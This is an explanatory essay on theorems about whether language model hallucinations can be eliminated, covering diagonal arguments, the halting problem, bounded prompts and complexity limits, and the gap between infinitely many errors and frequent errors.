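# Computability limits on language models and how often their errors occur

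## Two results that seem to contradict each other

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that takes in text and returns text. Language models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, usually called hallucinations. Whether better engineering could eliminate hallucinations completely is partly a mathematical question, and two mathematical results seem to give contradictory answers.

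*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proved that for any language model, whatever its design, training method or amount of training data, correct answers can be assigned to inputs in a way that makes the model wrong on infinitely many of them. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proved that, whatever the correct answers are, enough correct training data can bring the probability of a wrong answer as close to zero as desired. The later paper also includes a slightly stronger version of the 2024 theorem, so its positive result does not rest on finding a mistake in the earlier proof.

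### The vocabulary of the two proofs

Both groups work with the same small stock of notions. An imaginary airline with a chatbot on its website is enough to illustrate them.

A *string* is a finite sequence of symbols from a fixed alphabet of letters, digits, punctuation marks and the space. A passenger's question "Can I bring a guitar?" is a string of 21 symbols. A string can have any finite length, so there are infinitely many strings.

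In the theorems, a *language model* is a function h from strings to strings, so it returns exactly one output for every possible input. If a passenger asks about the guitar twice, the reply is the same both times. This is a simplification, because real chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. Suzuki and colleagues defend it by arguing that they only need to show that a good model exists, and a model without randomness is enough for that. They add that anyone who wants to avoid errors has reason to return the best known answer every time.

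The function must also be *computable*, which means that some program halts on every input with the right output. Putting a passenger list into alphabetical order is computable, since a clerk who follows fixed steps will eventually finish sorting any list. Every real language model is a program running on a computer, so the definition covers all of them, whatever their internal design. Because it sets no limit on time or memory, it also covers imaginary models far more powerful than any company could build.

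A set is *countable* if its members can be arranged in a numbered list where each has a definite position. All possible questions to the airline can be listed this way, with the shortest first and those of equal length in alphabetical order. "Can I bring a guitar?" then has an enormous but finite position number. Language models can also be listed, because they are programs and programs are strings of source code. The proof of the negative result uses that list, taking the models in order.

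The *ground truth*, F, is the rule that fixes which outputs are acceptable for each input. If the input s is "How many bags can I check in?", the airline might accept "Two", "Two bags" and "You may check in two bags", so F(s) is a set of strings. Xu and colleagues treat the special case in which each input has exactly one correct output. Suzuki and colleagues require at least one acceptable output for every input, even a question without a straight answer. Their example is the continuum hypothesis, a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets that can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics. "Yes" and "no" are both unacceptable answers to whether it is true, but saying that the axioms do not settle it is acceptable.

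Someone has to choose the ground truth F, and the choice is not always obvious. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) opens with a model whose prompt includes the statement that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. This reply is an error if F follows the supplied passage, but correct if F follows the real world. Neither theorem helps with this choice, because both assume that F has already been chosen.

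An *error* is an output outside F(s), and the *error set* of a model is the collection of all inputs on which it errs:

$$E(h) = \{\, s : h(s) \notin F(s) \,\}$$

For the airline, this is every question that the chatbot would get wrong, including questions that no passenger has ever typed or ever will.

What passengers do type is the business of the *input distribution*, written μ, which gives each possible input its probability of turning up. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that the airline only ever receives four questions. Sixty per cent of messages ask about baggage, 30 per cent about refunds, 9.9 per cent about changing seats and 0.1 per cent about travelling with a cello. The *error mass* of a model is the probability that it errs on a random input S with this distribution:

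$$\text{error mass} = \Pr\big(h(S) \notin F(S)\big), \qquad S \sim \mu$$

Suzuki and colleagues call this quantity the hallucination probability. It is the sum of the probabilities of the inputs in the error set. A chatbot that fails only on baggage has one input in its error set and an error mass of 0.6. A chatbot that fails on seats and cellos has two inputs in its error set and an error mass of 0.1. The second chatbot fails on more inputs but is wrong less often in use. Error mass also depends on what passengers ask. If an orchestra festival raises the cello question to a fifth of all messages, the second chatbot's error mass rises above 0.2 even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

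### The two theorems side by side

In their version of the negative theorem, Suzuki and colleagues prove that there is a ground truth F, with at least one acceptable output for every input, under which every language model has an infinite error set. Xu and colleagues had proved a slightly weaker result. For any list of models that a program can generate, they find one ground truth on which every model in the list fails infinitely often, and for any single model they find a ground truth, chosen for that model, on which it fails infinitely often. Neither version involves probability.

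The positive theorem concerns training methods, which are procedures that turn a set of examples into a model. It uses two tolerances, one for the error mass, say one in a thousand, and one for the probability of drawing an unrepresentative set of examples. Suzuki and colleagues show that, for any choice of these tolerances, there is a single training method that meets both for every ground truth and every input distribution, given enough examples. The examples must be what they call qualified, meaning that their inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive in use, and their answers are always acceptable.

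The results seem to conflict because "for every ground truth" includes the adversarial ground truth of the negative theorem. If a model is trained on that ground truth by the method of Suzuki and colleagues, with the tolerance set at one in a million, then with high probability it errs on infinitely many inputs but, on random inputs, errs less than once in a million on average. These two properties seem contradictory if "infinitely many errors" is read as "frequent errors".

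### Two meanings of "hallucination"

Part of the apparent contradiction comes from the word "hallucination", which ordinarily means a particular kind of mistake. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements", which are dangerous because they look like good answers. The researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the team, and it gave three different titles, all wrong. When they asked for his birthday, it gave three wrong dates.

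Xu and colleagues begin their paper with much the same meaning of "hallucination". They replace it in their definitions because using it in a proof would require a formal account of what sentences mean in the real world, and nobody has one. In their proof, a hallucination is any mismatch between the model's output and the ground truth. Suzuki and colleagues follow them and describe their own definition as "not semantic but rather formal".

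The formal definition includes many outputs that people wouldn't ordinarily call hallucinations. For example, Xu and colleagues list writing out every string of length n over a two-letter alphabet as a task prone to hallucination. For n = 20, there are 1,048,576 strings. A model that stops after fifty thousand has hallucinated in the formal sense, though most people would just call its answer incomplete. Gibberish also counts as hallucination, as do blank replies unless the ground truth accepts them.

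If a definition allows only one correct output per input, even a true statement can count as a hallucination. In an example of training data from Xu and colleagues, the question is whether a shark is a fish or a mammal, and the correct output is "Fish." Under their definition, a model that replied "A shark is a fish" would be hallucinating. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, objects that many sentences can have the same meaning, and that "I don't know" differs from the correct answer without being wrong. Suzuki and colleagues avoid the paraphrase problem by allowing a set of acceptable outputs for each input. Whether the set for a given question includes "I don't know" depends on the ground truth.

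This breadth makes the negative theorem less relevant to everyday worries, because infinitely many unacceptable outputs need not include even one fluent falsehood. For example, the model that Suzuki and colleagues construct for their own proof returns an empty string for any input that was not in its training data, so its errors are blanks, which would not mislead a user. The same breadth makes the positive theorem more useful. As long as the ground truth rejects false statements, every fluent falsehood is an error, so a bound on the probability of all errors also bounds the probability of the fluent falsehoods that people fear.

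### From the proof to the headlines

In April 2024, Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* introduced the proof by Xu and colleagues to general readers. The article opened with a New York law firm that a federal judge had fined $5,000 after a lawyer used ChatGPT to draft a brief that cited more than six nonexistent court cases. Later in the article, the three researchers explained by e-mail that for any model, there is a part of the real world that it cannot learn and where it will inevitably hallucinate.

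In the same article, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, objected that the proof, though apparently accurate, was too broad to explain why particular fabrications happen. He pointed out that models also fail on simple requests. The law firm's case supports his point. A program can check whether a court ever decided a given case by searching a finite register, so no limit of computability prevented ChatGPT from getting this right. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not account for errors on problems within a model's computational reach. The theorem supports the headline if "never stop" means "never reach zero errors on all conceivable inputs under every conceivable ground truth", but it has no bearing on how often lawyers will receive invented precedents.

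Later writers have often confused these two readings. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the theorem about infinitely many errors and concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". That is fair if "pervasive" means that every model hallucinates, but it does not follow that hallucinations are frequent, because the theorem does not address how often errors occur. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes more carefully from the same theorems that developers should try to reduce and manage hallucinations rather than eliminate them completely. In a May 2025 talk about his group's paper, Suzuki showed a Wikipedia article and the Nature feature *AI hallucinations can’t be stopped* (2025) as examples of discussions that take inevitability for granted.

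By then, people had begun to repeat the claim without tying it to a particular proof. Illinois Tech's *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, a university library guide, tells students that hallucinations are now known to be inevitable, so they must check facts. That would be good advice even if hallucinations were merely common. But the guide cites the OpenAI research behind the birthday example, and OpenAI's own summary of that research lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* nonetheless reported the same research as an admission that language models will always hallucinate.

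Another proof, by Vishal Sikka and his son Varin, reached the press in 2026. It concerns tasks that require more computation than a model performs for each response, a different limit from the one Xu and colleagues found, but the coverage was similar. Futurism's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* quoted Vishal Sikka as saying that there is no way such models can be reliable and, near the end, that other components built around a model can overcome its limits. Financial Express' *The ceiling problem* describes a hypothetical AI agent that reviews thousands of contracts without trouble for months and then meets one too complex for it. A proof that such contracts exist does not show how many there are, and whether a company should use the agent depends heavily on that number.

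The imaginary airline is in the same position. If the negative theorem implied a noticeable error rate in every deployment, then past some point spending on better data and more testing would be wasted, and the airline would have to have a person review every reply or keep the chatbot away from anything important. If it doesn't, the airline can measure the error rate and work to reduce it.

Xu and colleagues conclude, as a direct corollary of their results, that a model without outside aids, such as a knowledge base or human control, cannot be used automatically for any safety-critical decision. Suzuki and colleagues reply that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the data or the algorithm is at fault, never the diagonal argument used to prove the negative theorem. They also admit that it may not be realistic to prepare a dataset good enough for their own theorem. Before it takes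 either side's advice, the airline needs to know what each theorem assumes, how both can be true of the same chatbot, and what they leave undecided about the questions its own passengers will send.

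## Proof that every model errs on infinitely many inputs

Xu and colleagues prove their theorems with a diagonal argument, a technique Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. A diagonal argument takes a list of candidates and builds a new object that differs from each of them in at least one place, so the new object cannot be on the list. Here the candidates are language models and the new object is a ground truth.

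### Four chatbots and four questions

Suppose the imaginary airline is comparing four chatbots, $h_0$ to $h_3$, on four questions, $s_0$ to $s_3$. Each question asks for a whole number, such as the number of bags a passenger may check. The table shows the chatbots' replies and, below them, two possible sets of correct answers.

| | $s_0$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot $h_0$ | **2** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
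| Chatbot $h_1$ | 3 | **1** | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot $h_2$ | 0 | 1 | **4** | 0 |
| Chatbot $h_3$ | 0 | 2 | 0 | **2** |
| Ground truth A | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Ground truth B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Adding one to each bold number on the diagonal gives ground truth A. Chatbot $h_0$ replied 2 to $s_0$, so the correct answer to $s_0$ is 3. Chatbot $h_1$ replied 1 to $s_1$, so the correct answer to $s_1$ is 2, and so on. Every chatbot is therefore wrong at least once. This is like an airline reading the chatbots' replies and then writing baggage rules that contradict them. No real airline would do this, but the theorem only claims that such a ground truth exists.

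Xu and colleagues prove Theorem 1 by applying the same method to an infinite table, with a row for every model on a list and a column for every string. They define the correct answer to $s_i$ as a string other than model $i$'s output, such as the one after it in the numbered list of all strings.

Ground truth A guarantees only one error per model. Chatbot $h_1$ is wrong on $s_1$ and right on the other three questions. Xu and colleagues anticipate the objection that one error is negligible, and their Theorem 2 uses a stricter recipe, in which the correct answer to $s_i$ must differ from the outputs of all the models from 0 to $i$:

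$$f(s_i) \notin \{\, h_0(s_i),\ h_1(s_i),\ \dots,\ h_i(s_i) \,\}$$

Ground truth B follows this recipe by always taking the smallest number that is not among the replies to be avoided. On $s_2$, chatbots $h_0$, $h_1$ and $h_2$ replied 1, 5 and 4, so the correct answer is 0. On $s_3$, the four replies were 1, 3, 0 and 2, so the correct answer is 4. Chatbot $h_3$ is right on $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$, which is possible because its replies played no part in choosing those answers. From $s_3$ onward, the correct answer must differ from $h_3$'s reply, so in the infinite table $h_3$ is never right again.

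In general, model $k$ errs on $s_k$, $s_{k+1}$ and every later input, so under this ground truth it can be right on at most $k$ inputs. This is stronger than erring infinitely often, which a model would also do if it failed only on every second input. The construction works only because there are infinitely many possible outputs. If the only possible answers were "yes" and "no" and two models disagreed on an input, no ground truth could make both wrong.

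### Why further training does not help

The chatbots in the table never learn anything, and one might hope that a model could escape by training on more examples. Xu and colleagues rule this out by giving each stage of training a row of its own. A model before training is one function from strings to strings, the same model after one example is another, and so on without end. A formula due to Cantor merges all these sequences into a single list, by putting model $i$ after $j$ examples in row

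$$k = \frac{(i+j)(i+j+1)}{2} + j.$$

Model 2 after one example, for instance, goes in row 7.

The ground truth can depend on the outputs of models trained on it without circularity because $k$ is never smaller than $j$. If the examples arrive in the order of the list, the first $j$ examples cover only the answers to $s_0$ through $s_{j-1}$, which are already settled when the construction reaches $s_k$. All the guaranteed errors therefore fall on inputs that the model has not been trained on.

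A model that reviews its own draft before replying is still one program that turns strings into strings, and so is a group of models that vote on the answer. The diagonal argument therefore applies to both. Xu and colleagues conclude that asking a model to reason step by step or verify its answers cannot eliminate its errors for every ground truth. They exempt outside tools such as databases, which supply information about the ground truth that the training examples do not.

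### Lists that a program can produce

Theorems 1 and 2 apply only to *computably enumerable* sets of models, meaning sets whose members a program can list one after another. Xu and colleagues impose this restriction so that the ground truth $f$ is itself computable. To compute $f(s_i)$, a program has to list the first $i+1$ models, run each of them on $s_i$ and pick a string that none of them returned.

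The restriction matters little in practice. Xu and colleagues point out that all the language models proposed so far run in polynomial time, meaning the number of computing steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A program can list every model of this kind by pairing each possible piece of source code with each possible polynomial time limit, where each pair returns a blank if its time runs out. So there is a single computable ground truth for which every polynomial-time model, including any not yet built, errs on all but finitely many inputs.

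No program can list the full set of language models, or *total computable functions* in mathematical terms. If a program could, applying the recipe for ground truth A to its list would give a computable function with an answer for every string. That function would have to be on the list, say in row $k$. But by construction its answer to $s_k$ differs from the answer in row $k$, which is a contradiction. Printing all possible source code and deleting the programs that sometimes run forever won't work, because no program can always tell which ones to delete.

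A numbered list of all computable models exists as a mathematical object, but no program can print it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* treats this list as something a program can produce, and so describes the resulting ground truth as computable. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2025) also lists all models and calls the ground truth computable. The ground truth can't be computable in either case, because a program that computed it would be a model with no errors, and that model would be on the list. Restricting the list, as Xu and colleagues do, repairs both arguments.

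The proof in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that every model errs on infinitely many inputs has another problem. It defines the correct answer to input $k$ to differ from the output of the model whose number is the remainder when $k$ is divided by $k+1$. That remainder is always $k$, so each model is used exactly once and the proof establishes only one error per model. Using the models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on would give the intended result, because every model then comes up infinitely often.

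### A different ground truth for each model

Theorem 3 of Xu and colleagues extends Theorem 2 from a list of models to any single computable model, however slow. A program can list all the stages of the model's training, so Theorem 2 applies to them. There is therefore a computable ground truth for which every stage errs on infinitely many inputs.

The order of the words "any" and "there is" matters a great deal. Write $E_f(h)$ for the error set of model $h$ under ground truth $f$, with $\forall$ for "for every" and $\exists$ for "there is". If $h$ ranges over the computable models and $f$ over the computable ground truths, both of these statements are true:

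$$\forall h\ \exists f:\ E_f(h)\ \text{is infinite}$$

$$\forall f\ \exists h:\ E_f(h)\ \text{is empty}$$

The upper line is Theorem 3. The lower line is trivially true, because any program that computes $f$ is itself a language model in the sense of the theorems and never errs on $f$. For example, let the ground truth be the correct sum when the input is an addition problem and a blank otherwise. There are infinitely many addition problems, and a short program gets all of them right. By Theorem 3, the same program errs infinitely often on some other ground truth, but those errors don't matter to someone who only wants sums.

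Theorem 3 therefore rules out a universal learner, which could become perfect on any computable ground truth after enough examples. It does not rule out a perfect model for a particular task. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues show that if a program can list a set of total computable functions, a single training procedure can learn every one of them without error. The learner, which goes back to Mark Gold's work in 1967, searches down the list and uses the first function that agrees with all the examples so far. Each wrong function above the right one disagrees with it on some input, so a finite number of well-chosen examples can eliminate them all. Conversely, the ground truths that any one procedure can learn perfectly all belong to a list that a program can produce. The ground truth that Theorem 3 constructs to make Gold's learner fail must therefore be outside the list that the learner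 searches.

Xu and colleagues give a more familiar-looking case in their Theorem 4, where the ground truth is a ranking, such as films by merit or events by date. The ranking still depends on the model's answers. Suppose that a model has been trained on every comparison among the first $2n$ items and is then asked whether item $2n+1$ comes before item $2n$ (the numbering starts at zero, so both are new). The construction places item $2n+1$ after item $2n$ if the model answers yes and before it if the model answers no, so either answer is wrong. Both items go after all the earlier ones, so the ranking stays consistent and the training examples could not have revealed their order.

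They also tested five Llama and GPT models from 2023 and 2024 on a ranking task. The models saw examples of binary numbers in order, with the digits written as letters and "less than" as a dollar sign, and had to judge new comparisons. All five failed. But the hidden ranking was the usual order of the numbers, which a few lines of code can compute, so Theorem 4 does not explain the failure. Nor does it explain the failures in another test, in which the models had to return a given character of a string. All five could return the first character, but none could reliably return the fifth from strings of 256 characters or more. Xu and colleagues present this as a task that some models can learn perfectly, and suggest that the training data or the models fell short of what is theoretically possible. These experiments are therefore not evidence that limits on computability cause language models'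 mistakes.

### One ground truth for all models

Suzuki and colleagues reverse the order of the quantifiers in their stronger version, Theorem 8:

$$\exists F\ \forall h:\ E_F(h)\ \text{is infinite}$$

The proof applies the construction behind ground truth B to the numbered list of all models. The only acceptable answer to $s_i$ is the first string, in a fixed order, that none of the first $i$ models returns on $s_i$. Such a string always exists, since finitely many models return only finitely many strings on $s_i$. Model $k$ therefore errs on $s_k$ and every later input.

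This ground truth is not computable. A program that computed it would be one of the models on the list, so it would have to differ from itself. Allowing several acceptable answers per input does not change this, because a program that found an acceptable answer to every input would be a model without errors. No computable ground truth can make every model err, because some model matches it. Xu and colleagues restrict the list of models to keep the ground truth computable, while Suzuki and colleagues include every model and accept a ground truth that is not computable.

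How much Theorem 8 matters therefore depends partly on whether real ground truths can be uncomputable. An airline could not use the theorem's ground truth as its baggage policy, because no set of written rules that a clerk could follow step by step would produce the answers. Suzuki and colleagues still decline to assume that the ground truth is computable. They argue that nobody can guarantee this for natural language, and that a reply to the negative results would be unconvincing if it excluded the cases those results depend on. That is the right choice for a worst-case proof. It is reasonable, though, to assume that a finite set of airline rules is computable, in which case a perfect model exists, though training may not find it.

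A model's position on the list also affects where its guaranteed errors begin. If the list is ordered by program length, a model whose shortest program has a billion symbols comes so late that its guaranteed errors begin only with inputs about a billion symbols long. It may well make mistakes on shorter inputs, but this proof does not show that it does.

Suzuki and colleagues also claim a technical improvement. They say that Xu and colleagues pick each differing string arbitrarily, which over infinitely many inputs requires the axiom of choice, an assumption about infinite sets that some mathematicians prefer to avoid. Suzuki and colleagues instead take the first suitable string, which removes the need for the axiom. This is a small improvement, because strings already come in a numbered order, so a rule for picking one is always available.

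### A question that no model can always answer

In all the proofs so far, the correct answers depend on the models' outputs. A sceptic might object that facts about the world aren't chosen to contradict a model. Another proof of infinitely many errors avoids this objection by using a question whose answers are fixed before any model exists.

The *halting problem* is to decide whether a given program eventually halts on a given input or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose that a model $h$ always answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether a program $p$ halts on its own source code. We can then write a program $D$ that takes a program's source code as input, queries $h$ about that program, and loops forever if $h$ answers "yes" or halts if $h$ answers "no". When $D$ runs on its own source code, it does the opposite of what $h$ answered,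 so $h$ is wrong about $D$.

This is still a diagonal argument, as Suzuki and colleagues observe, with programs as the rows and their source code as the columns. But here the model determines only which program it will get wrong, and whether any particular program halts does not depend on language models.

*Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) states the general rule for sets of whole numbers that can be defined in mathematical language but not computed. Any computable system that must answer "yes" or "no" to whether each number belongs to such a set will give at least one wrong answer, because a system that was always right would compute the set. Imamura calls this fact trivial and treats it as background to his own subject, systems that may decline to answer.

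The general rule guarantees only one error, but a short argument shows that there are infinitely many. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* gives a sound version of this argument for the halting problem. Suppose that a model errs on only finitely many programs. A table could then list those programs with the correct answer beside each. A new program could look up any given program in the table and consult the model only if it isn't there. The new program would always be right, so it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The model must therefore err on infinitely many programs. The proof holds even if nobody knows how to fill in the table, because a correct finite table still exists, and so does the program that contains it.

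Shi and colleagues extend the argument to models that choose their answers partly at random. Suppose such a model were more likely than not to answer correctly on all but finitely many programs. Another program could then work out which answer the model favours, return it, and use a table for the exceptions. This would again solve the halting problem. So a randomised model does no better than a coin toss on infinitely many programs.

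The best-known application of the halting problem to hallucination is *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (Banerjee and colleagues, 2024). According to *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), Banerjee and colleagues argue from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that a model cannot verify its own responses because its training data is incomplete, and then reduce the detection of a model's own hallucinations to the halting problem. They conclude that every stage of a model's operation, from compiling the training data to generating text, has a non-zero probability of producing hallucinations, and that neither better architecture nor fact-checking can eliminate them.

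The halting problem does not support that conclusion by itself. Undecidability means that every program fails on some input from an infinite family. Turning this into a probability requires an input distribution, and even then a non-zero probability could be one in a trillion. No model can be right about all programs, but for any single program, either "it halts" or "it doesn't" is correct, and some model gives that answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* gives "Will this loop terminate?" as an example of a question that users naturally ask and that inherits the impossibility, but many loops are easy to judge, such as one that counts to ten and stops.

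Yes-or-no questions also show that a model's making infinitely many errors tells us little about its performance. For any model that answers every halting question, we can build a second model that always gives the opposite answer. The second model must also err infinitely often, and it errs exactly where the first is right. So every such model is right about infinitely many programs and wrong about infinitely many, and the proof does not establish which happens more often. Imamura notes that his results do not estimate how often hallucinations occur in practice, and Xu and colleagues list measuring that risk in real-world problems as an open question.

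## Bounded prompts, limited computing time and outside tools

Deployed chatbots accept prompts up to a fixed length, reply within seconds or minutes, and can often use a search engine or calculator. The theorems are about functions on all finite strings, with no limit on computing time. Xu and colleagues apply their result to real systems by arguing that the formal world they define is part of the real world, so hallucination cannot be eliminated in the real world either. They add that real models must also fail because the models in their proof fail despite being far more powerful.

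The argument from strength is sound, and for each real model there is a ground truth on which it errs infinitely often. But the argument gives no reason to think that anyone needs answers from that ground truth. Bowen Xu describes the setting as an "adversarial world". Suzuki and colleagues similarly point out that computers are good at many functions people care about, even though uncomputable functions vastly outnumber computable ones.

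The argument is more convincing when applied to a real model that people use as a general problem solver. Suppose that a prompt can contain any program and any input for it, and that the correct reply is whatever the program returns, if it returns anything. This ground truth includes every computable function, and no model always replies correctly, for much the same reason that no model always solves the halting problem. The ground truth reflects real use, since people ask chatbots what a piece of code returns. But the proof needs prompts of unlimited length and programs with unlimited running time.

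### A finite number of prompts

Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The *context window* is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, mention windows of a million tokens or more for Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a limit of L tokens, the number of possible prompts is

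$$V + V^2 + \dots + V^L = \frac{V^{L+1} - V}{V - 1}.$$

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of one million tokens per prompt, there are $(10^5)^{1{,}000{,}000} = 10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ possible prompts of the maximum length alone, compared with about $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. The number of prompts is still finite, however, and this changes which computability results apply.

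Every function on a finite set is computable, because a program can contain a table with the right answer beside each input. This is true even of the halting problem restricted to programs of up to a million tokens. No single program can produce the correct table for every length limit, since it would then solve the full halting problem, but a correct table exists for each limit, whether or not anyone could fill it in. So computability theory doesn't imply that a model with bounded prompts must make errors.

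A chatbot that accepts only finitely many prompts also can't err on infinitely many of them. We could still treat a real chatbot as a function on all strings by supposing that it replies "Your message is too long" to anything over the limit. It would then make infinitely many errors if the ground truth requires proper answers to messages over the limit, but possibly only on messages that nobody can send.

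Xu and colleagues mention an airline that was held liable for bad advice its chatbot gave a passenger. Computability limits don't explain the error, because an airline's rules fit in a finite document and passengers' questions are short.

A perfect table would be too large. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* shows this by counting functions and programs. For example, if every prompt is a yes-or-no question, N prompts have $2^N$ possible answer keys. There are fewer than $2^{c+1}$ programs of at most c bits, and each matches only one key. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up about $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits, while a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{15}$ prompts of exactly three tokens. All possible models of that size together could therefore match only a tiny fraction of the answer keys for three-token prompts.

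This count treats all answer keys equally, including those with no pattern. Arithmetic has short rules that cover a huge number of prompts, so its answer key takes up very little space. The count also guarantees only one error for each key the model can't match. Storage is still an obstacle where facts follow no rule, and so is finding the correct answers to learn from. Giving the model files to read and write lets it work with more text than its context window holds, though disk space is also finite.

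### Problems that take too long

A model that can't look up an answer has to work it out in limited time. Xu and colleagues list several problems on which every polynomial-time model must eventually fail. For some of these problems, the result assumes that two classes of problems, P and NP, are different.

| Problem | Task | Reason for the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | Write out every string of length n over two letters | Needs at least $2^n$ steps |
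| Presburger arithmetic | Decide whether a statement about whole numbers with addition and order, but no multiplication, is true | Needs at least $2^{2^{cn}}$ steps for some statements of length n |
| Subset sum | Decide whether some of n given integers add up to a given total | NP-complete |
| Satisfiability | Decide whether some choice of true and false for n variables makes a logical formula true | NP-complete |

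Listing is hard only because the list is long, but Presburger arithmetic is hard even though each answer is a single "yes" or "no". One true statement of this arithmetic is "Every number is either twice some number or one more than twice some number". A program can decide whether any such statement is true, but Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that every program that does so is extremely slow on some statements. The constant c in the table is positive, and its exact value depends on how one writes the statements. If it were 0.1, some statements of 100 symbols would need at least $2^{1024}$ steps, a number with 309 digits.

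The difficulty of subset sum and satisfiability depends on the assumption that P and NP differ, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. In subset sum, for example, checking that three of the given integers add up to the total only requires adding them, but finding them may take a long search. Both problems are NP-complete, which means that they are among the hardest in NP and that a polynomial-time method for either would give one for every problem in NP.

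If P and NP differ, every polynomial-time model errs on infinitely many satisfiability problems. If it erred on only finitely many, a table of the correct answers to those problems would fix it, as in the argument for the halting problem. This result concerns the worst cases as formulas grow without limit. It doesn't establish how many formulas of a given length are hard or whether they come up in practice, and it doesn't rule out solving every formula up to a fixed size. A formula with 30 variables, for example, has about a billion combinations of true and false, which an ordinary computer can try.

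Wang, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *PEA*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1 on 199 instances of an NP-complete satisfiability problem. Answering directly, GPT-4o solved one and o1 solved 123. They then asked each model to write a program that tries every combination, and ran the programs. Each program solved all 199 instances, averaging about a tenth of a second or less per instance. Since brute force was enough to solve these formulas, NP-completeness can't be the reason the models failed on them.

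Sikka and Sikka look for a tighter limit in the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer performs roughly N²·d operations to process N tokens, each represented by d numbers, whatever the text is about. They found that a small Llama model always performed 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt, whether the prompt asked about renewable energy or posed an algebra puzzle. Their theorem states that a model will unavoidably hallucinate on a task that takes n³ steps or more, where n is smaller than N. Their proof cites the time-hierarchy theorem of 1965, which shows that some problems can be solved in a larger amount of time but not in a smaller one.

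The theorem as stated doesn't follow, and one of the paper's examples shows why. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the usual method takes n³ multiplications. The prompt has to contain both matrices, which have 2n² entries in total, so N is at least 2n² and N²·d is at least 4n⁴·d. The model therefore performs more operations than the task needs, though they may not be the right ones.

The limit also applies to each new token, and a model that writes more tokens does more computing in total. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this helps reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They argue that each step is subject to the same limit and that the token budget is too small for many tasks. The budget does constrain models, since no model can complete a task that needs more operations than it performs in its whole reply. The limit on each step is less of an obstacle, because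 many small steps can add up to a long calculation, as in long division. Sikka and Sikka also count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it by accident, so their conclusion covers some correct answers as well as wrong ones.

Their case against using one model to check another has a similar weakness. By their count, confirming that a route through 20 cities is the shortest means comparing about $10^{17}$ routes. An exact method that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 needs on the order of $20^2 \cdot 2^{20}$ steps, or about 400 million. The number of steps still grows exponentially, so the method becomes impractical for large enough maps, but 20 cities are easy.

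### The listing experiment of 2024

Xu and colleagues tested the listing problem on five models between December 2023 and May 2024. They asked each model for all strings of a given length over two or three letters, and told it to answer directly, not with a script. Each model had three attempts at each task and passed if any attempt contained all the right strings and no others, with repetitions allowed. The table gives the greatest length at which each model passed, with the number of strings in brackets.

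| Model | Two letters | Three letters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 2 (4) | 1 (3) |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 3 (8) | 3 (27) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5 (32) | 3 (27) |
| GPT-4 | 6 (64) | 4 (81) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 (64) | 5 (243) |

All five models failed to list all 128 strings of length 7 over two letters. Xu and colleagues present this result as empirical validation of their claim that polynomial-time models hallucinate on this task. They also find the failure surprising because the complete answer is only 896 characters, far shorter than the models' context windows.

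The surprise is a good reason to doubt that the experiment supports the theorem. At length 7, the lower bound of $2^n$ steps is only 128 steps, and even the small Llama model that Sikka and Sikka measured performs billions of operations per token. If each letter took one token, the list would first exceed a context window of a million tokens at length 16. Exponential growth would begin to matter for a model with that window at roughly that length, and GPT-4 failed at much shorter lengths.

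The pattern of failures doesn't fit a limit on computing either. GPT-4 Turbo listed 243 strings made from three letters but failed to list 128 made from two. Llama 3 listed 27 strings made from three letters but not 16 made from two. GPT-4 Turbo also failed the 243-string task when the letters were x, y and z instead of a, b and c, although the computation is identical. Xu and colleagues conclude that the number of parameters makes no significant difference, but GPT-4's longest two-letter list was sixteen times as long as Llama 2's. The experiment is better read as a test of how reliably models of that period could do a repetitive task.

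### Longer lists and newer models

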